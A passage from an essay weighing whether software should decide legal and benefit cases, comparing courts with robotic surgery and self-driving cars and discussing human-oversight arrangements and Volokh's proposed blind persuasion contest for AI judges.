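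He admits that this could change. People now trust computers to fly aircraft and hand out cash, which would have surprised earlier generations. He also points out that what people call "judgment" can be bias, and that software that proved fairer than judges might in time seem more legitimate.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because patients also care about how doctors treat them, as Plato's example suggests. But there are other differences.

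| | Surgery | Driving | Hard legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people check the result? | Mostly, by measuring and following up | Mostly, by counting crashes | Only the facts and the arithmetic |
| How quickly must a person act? | Within seconds if an artery bleeds | Within seconds in an emergency | Usually within days or weeks |
| Is it safe to stop? | Sometimes | Usually, in a suitable place | It depends on who bears the delay |
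| Have those affected agreed? | The patient usually has | Passengers have, pedestrians haven't | Rarely, outside arbitration |

Law's clearest advantage over driving is time. The operator in Tempe had only seconds to react, so her failure is no evidence that an official with a week to read a file will also fail. But agencies can remove this advantage by giving officials so many files that they have only minutes for each.

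A safe default is harder to arrange in law than in a car, which can pull over. A council can do something similar by paying Ms Hale until an official decides, but it may not get the money back. If it doesn't pay her, she may lose the flat while she waits. In a custody dispute, no interim arrangement is neutral, because the child has to live somewhere while the judge decides and may have settled there a year later.

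The comparison with robotic surgery is weakest on consent. A patient who distrusts a robot can look for another surgeon, but Ms Hale can't take her claim to another council if she distrusts the software. Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with self-driving cars either, but they can at least cite crash figures if they want the cars removed.

The lack of checkable results matters most. If robots come to stitch bowels more reliably than surgeons do, hospitals will be able to show it, and may stop having someone watch every stitch. No similar record could show that a machine answers open legal questions better or worse than a judge. The comparison with surgery is more useful for understanding the people who supervise machines, who lose attention and practice whatever the machine does. Tasioulas expects judges to lose skill much as surgeons might, since discussing imaginary cases doesn't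 exercise judgement as deciding real ones does. People would then be less able to tell when the machines were going wrong.

Cox also distinguishes driving from the work of courts. Drivers aim to avoid dilemmas and have no time to think when one arises. Even human drivers rely on rules they learned beforehand, such as not swerving for squirrels, so it makes sense to decide in advance what a self-driving car should do. Courts, however, may exist partly to confront hard questions, and a court that settled them all beforehand would be avoiding some of its work. A benefit office is somewhere in between. Its main purpose is to pay the right people promptly, so it might reasonably adopt a rule of thumb that a court should not.

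Amoroso and Tamburrini draw their lessons for courts from autonomous weapons and surgical robots. They give the person three jobs: to catch the machine's errors, to be accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's freedom and welfare. How closely the person must control the machine depends on its task, its surroundings and how it works. For example, a surgeon has to watch a robot that stitches bowel more closely than one that mills bone. In a court, the surroundings are the area of law, so a judge can leave more to a machine in a dispute over a small debt than in one over a child.

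### A person for every case, or only on appeal

If a person decided every case, no filter would be needed, and nobody would lose a hearing because a program had wrongly classified her claim as easy. This also fits Tasioulas's argument, which makes no exception for easy cases. The main objection is that people's attention is scarce. Wu points out that the legal system already copes with the shortage through plea agreements, private arbitration and class actions, so many disputes never get a judge's full attention. In a benefit office, officials who work through the easy claims have less time for Mr Dunn's.

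At the other extreme, a machine could decide everything and a person could hear only appeals. Wu describes a version of this at Facebook and Google. Software blocks some banned material, such as Al Qaeda videos, before anyone sees it, while a complaint about an offensive joke may go through several stages and eventually reach a person. Wu thinks a similar division between easy and hard questions is a likely model for the law, and could be a good one if it uses people's attention wisely instead of merely cutting costs. Relying on appeals suits posts fairly well, because someone whose joke disappears will usually notice and can complain in a minute, but benefit claimants who are ill or have moved house may not appeal.

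Amoroso and Tamburrini set out four arrangements for courts, and judge them by what is at stake.

| Arrangement | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person decides with a program's help | Anywhere, with training and an intelligible program |
| A program proposes a decision and a person approves it | Routine steps, and at most this for personal freedom or family life |
| A program decides and a person reviews it if a party asks | Routine steps, but not personal freedom or family life |
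| A program's decision is final | Only rights that people can give up, if everyone concerned gives informed consent |

They reject review on request for a custody dispute because a machine would decide where the child lives, even if only for a while. This seems right, since a later correction can't give back the months in between. Their second arrangement has the flaw that accepting the program's proposal is less work than departing from it, because the person has to justify only a departure. A court could fix this by requiring reasons either way.

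### Machines that persuade

Volokh would eventually let machines decide hard cases as well. He proposes a contest he names after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten ordinary judges all write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each one. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, Volokh thinks it is good enough to be a judge. He doesn't require it to match the best judges, because the courts it would serve also have ordinary ones.

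Volokh compares the next step to promotion in a law firm. Partners check a junior lawyer's drafts for some years, and once they trust her work, they make her a partner and stop checking. A court could treat a program the same way, starting by having it write drafts for a judge to edit. Volokh's whole argument depends on the software working, and he takes hacking and hidden glitches seriously as practical obstacles.

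The contest suits hard cases because it doesn't require a known correct answer. Posner and Saran had to treat one state's law as correct to score GPT-5, while Volokh's panel only has to say what persuades it. Some people want compassion from a judge. Volokh replies that the panel can look for compassionate judgments, and that if the machine's judgments seem the most compassionate, it shouldn't matter that the machine feels nothing.

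But an able lawyer can write a persuasive opinion for either side of a hard case. A panel that reads only the program's opinion for the plaintiff and agrees with it might have agreed just as readily with an opinion for the defendant. Volokh expects the program to compare the arguments for each result and choose the most persuasive. He also wants evaluators to vote for an opinion only if they believe its result is correct, not merely because it is well written. These requirements are sensible, but they don't show that the evaluators would have rejected the opposite opinion.

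The organisers could find out by having the program write the best opinion it can for each side. Half of the panel would read one opinion and half would read the other. If both halves agreed with the opinion they read, their agreement would be evidence of little more than good writing. Human judges should take the same test, since their opinions may well do no better.

Volokh recognises that fact-finding needs a different contest. He suggests giving the program and the judges recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, for example because they have held back a decisive piece of evidence. This would measure accuracy directly, and it might also be more useful to a benefit office, where much of the work is finding out what happened.

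Volokh suggests trying AI judges first in private arbitration, where both sides can agree to use them. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test disputes and approve only a program whose results both could accept. This comes close to the one situation in which Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a machine's decision be final, as long as the consumers understand what they are agreeing to. A good record in arbitration would be evidence about the program's speed, cost and perhaps fact-finding, but it would not show that a court may impose the program on someone who has not agreed to it. Volokh thinks that most American courts should adopt AI judges only after a constitutional amendment.
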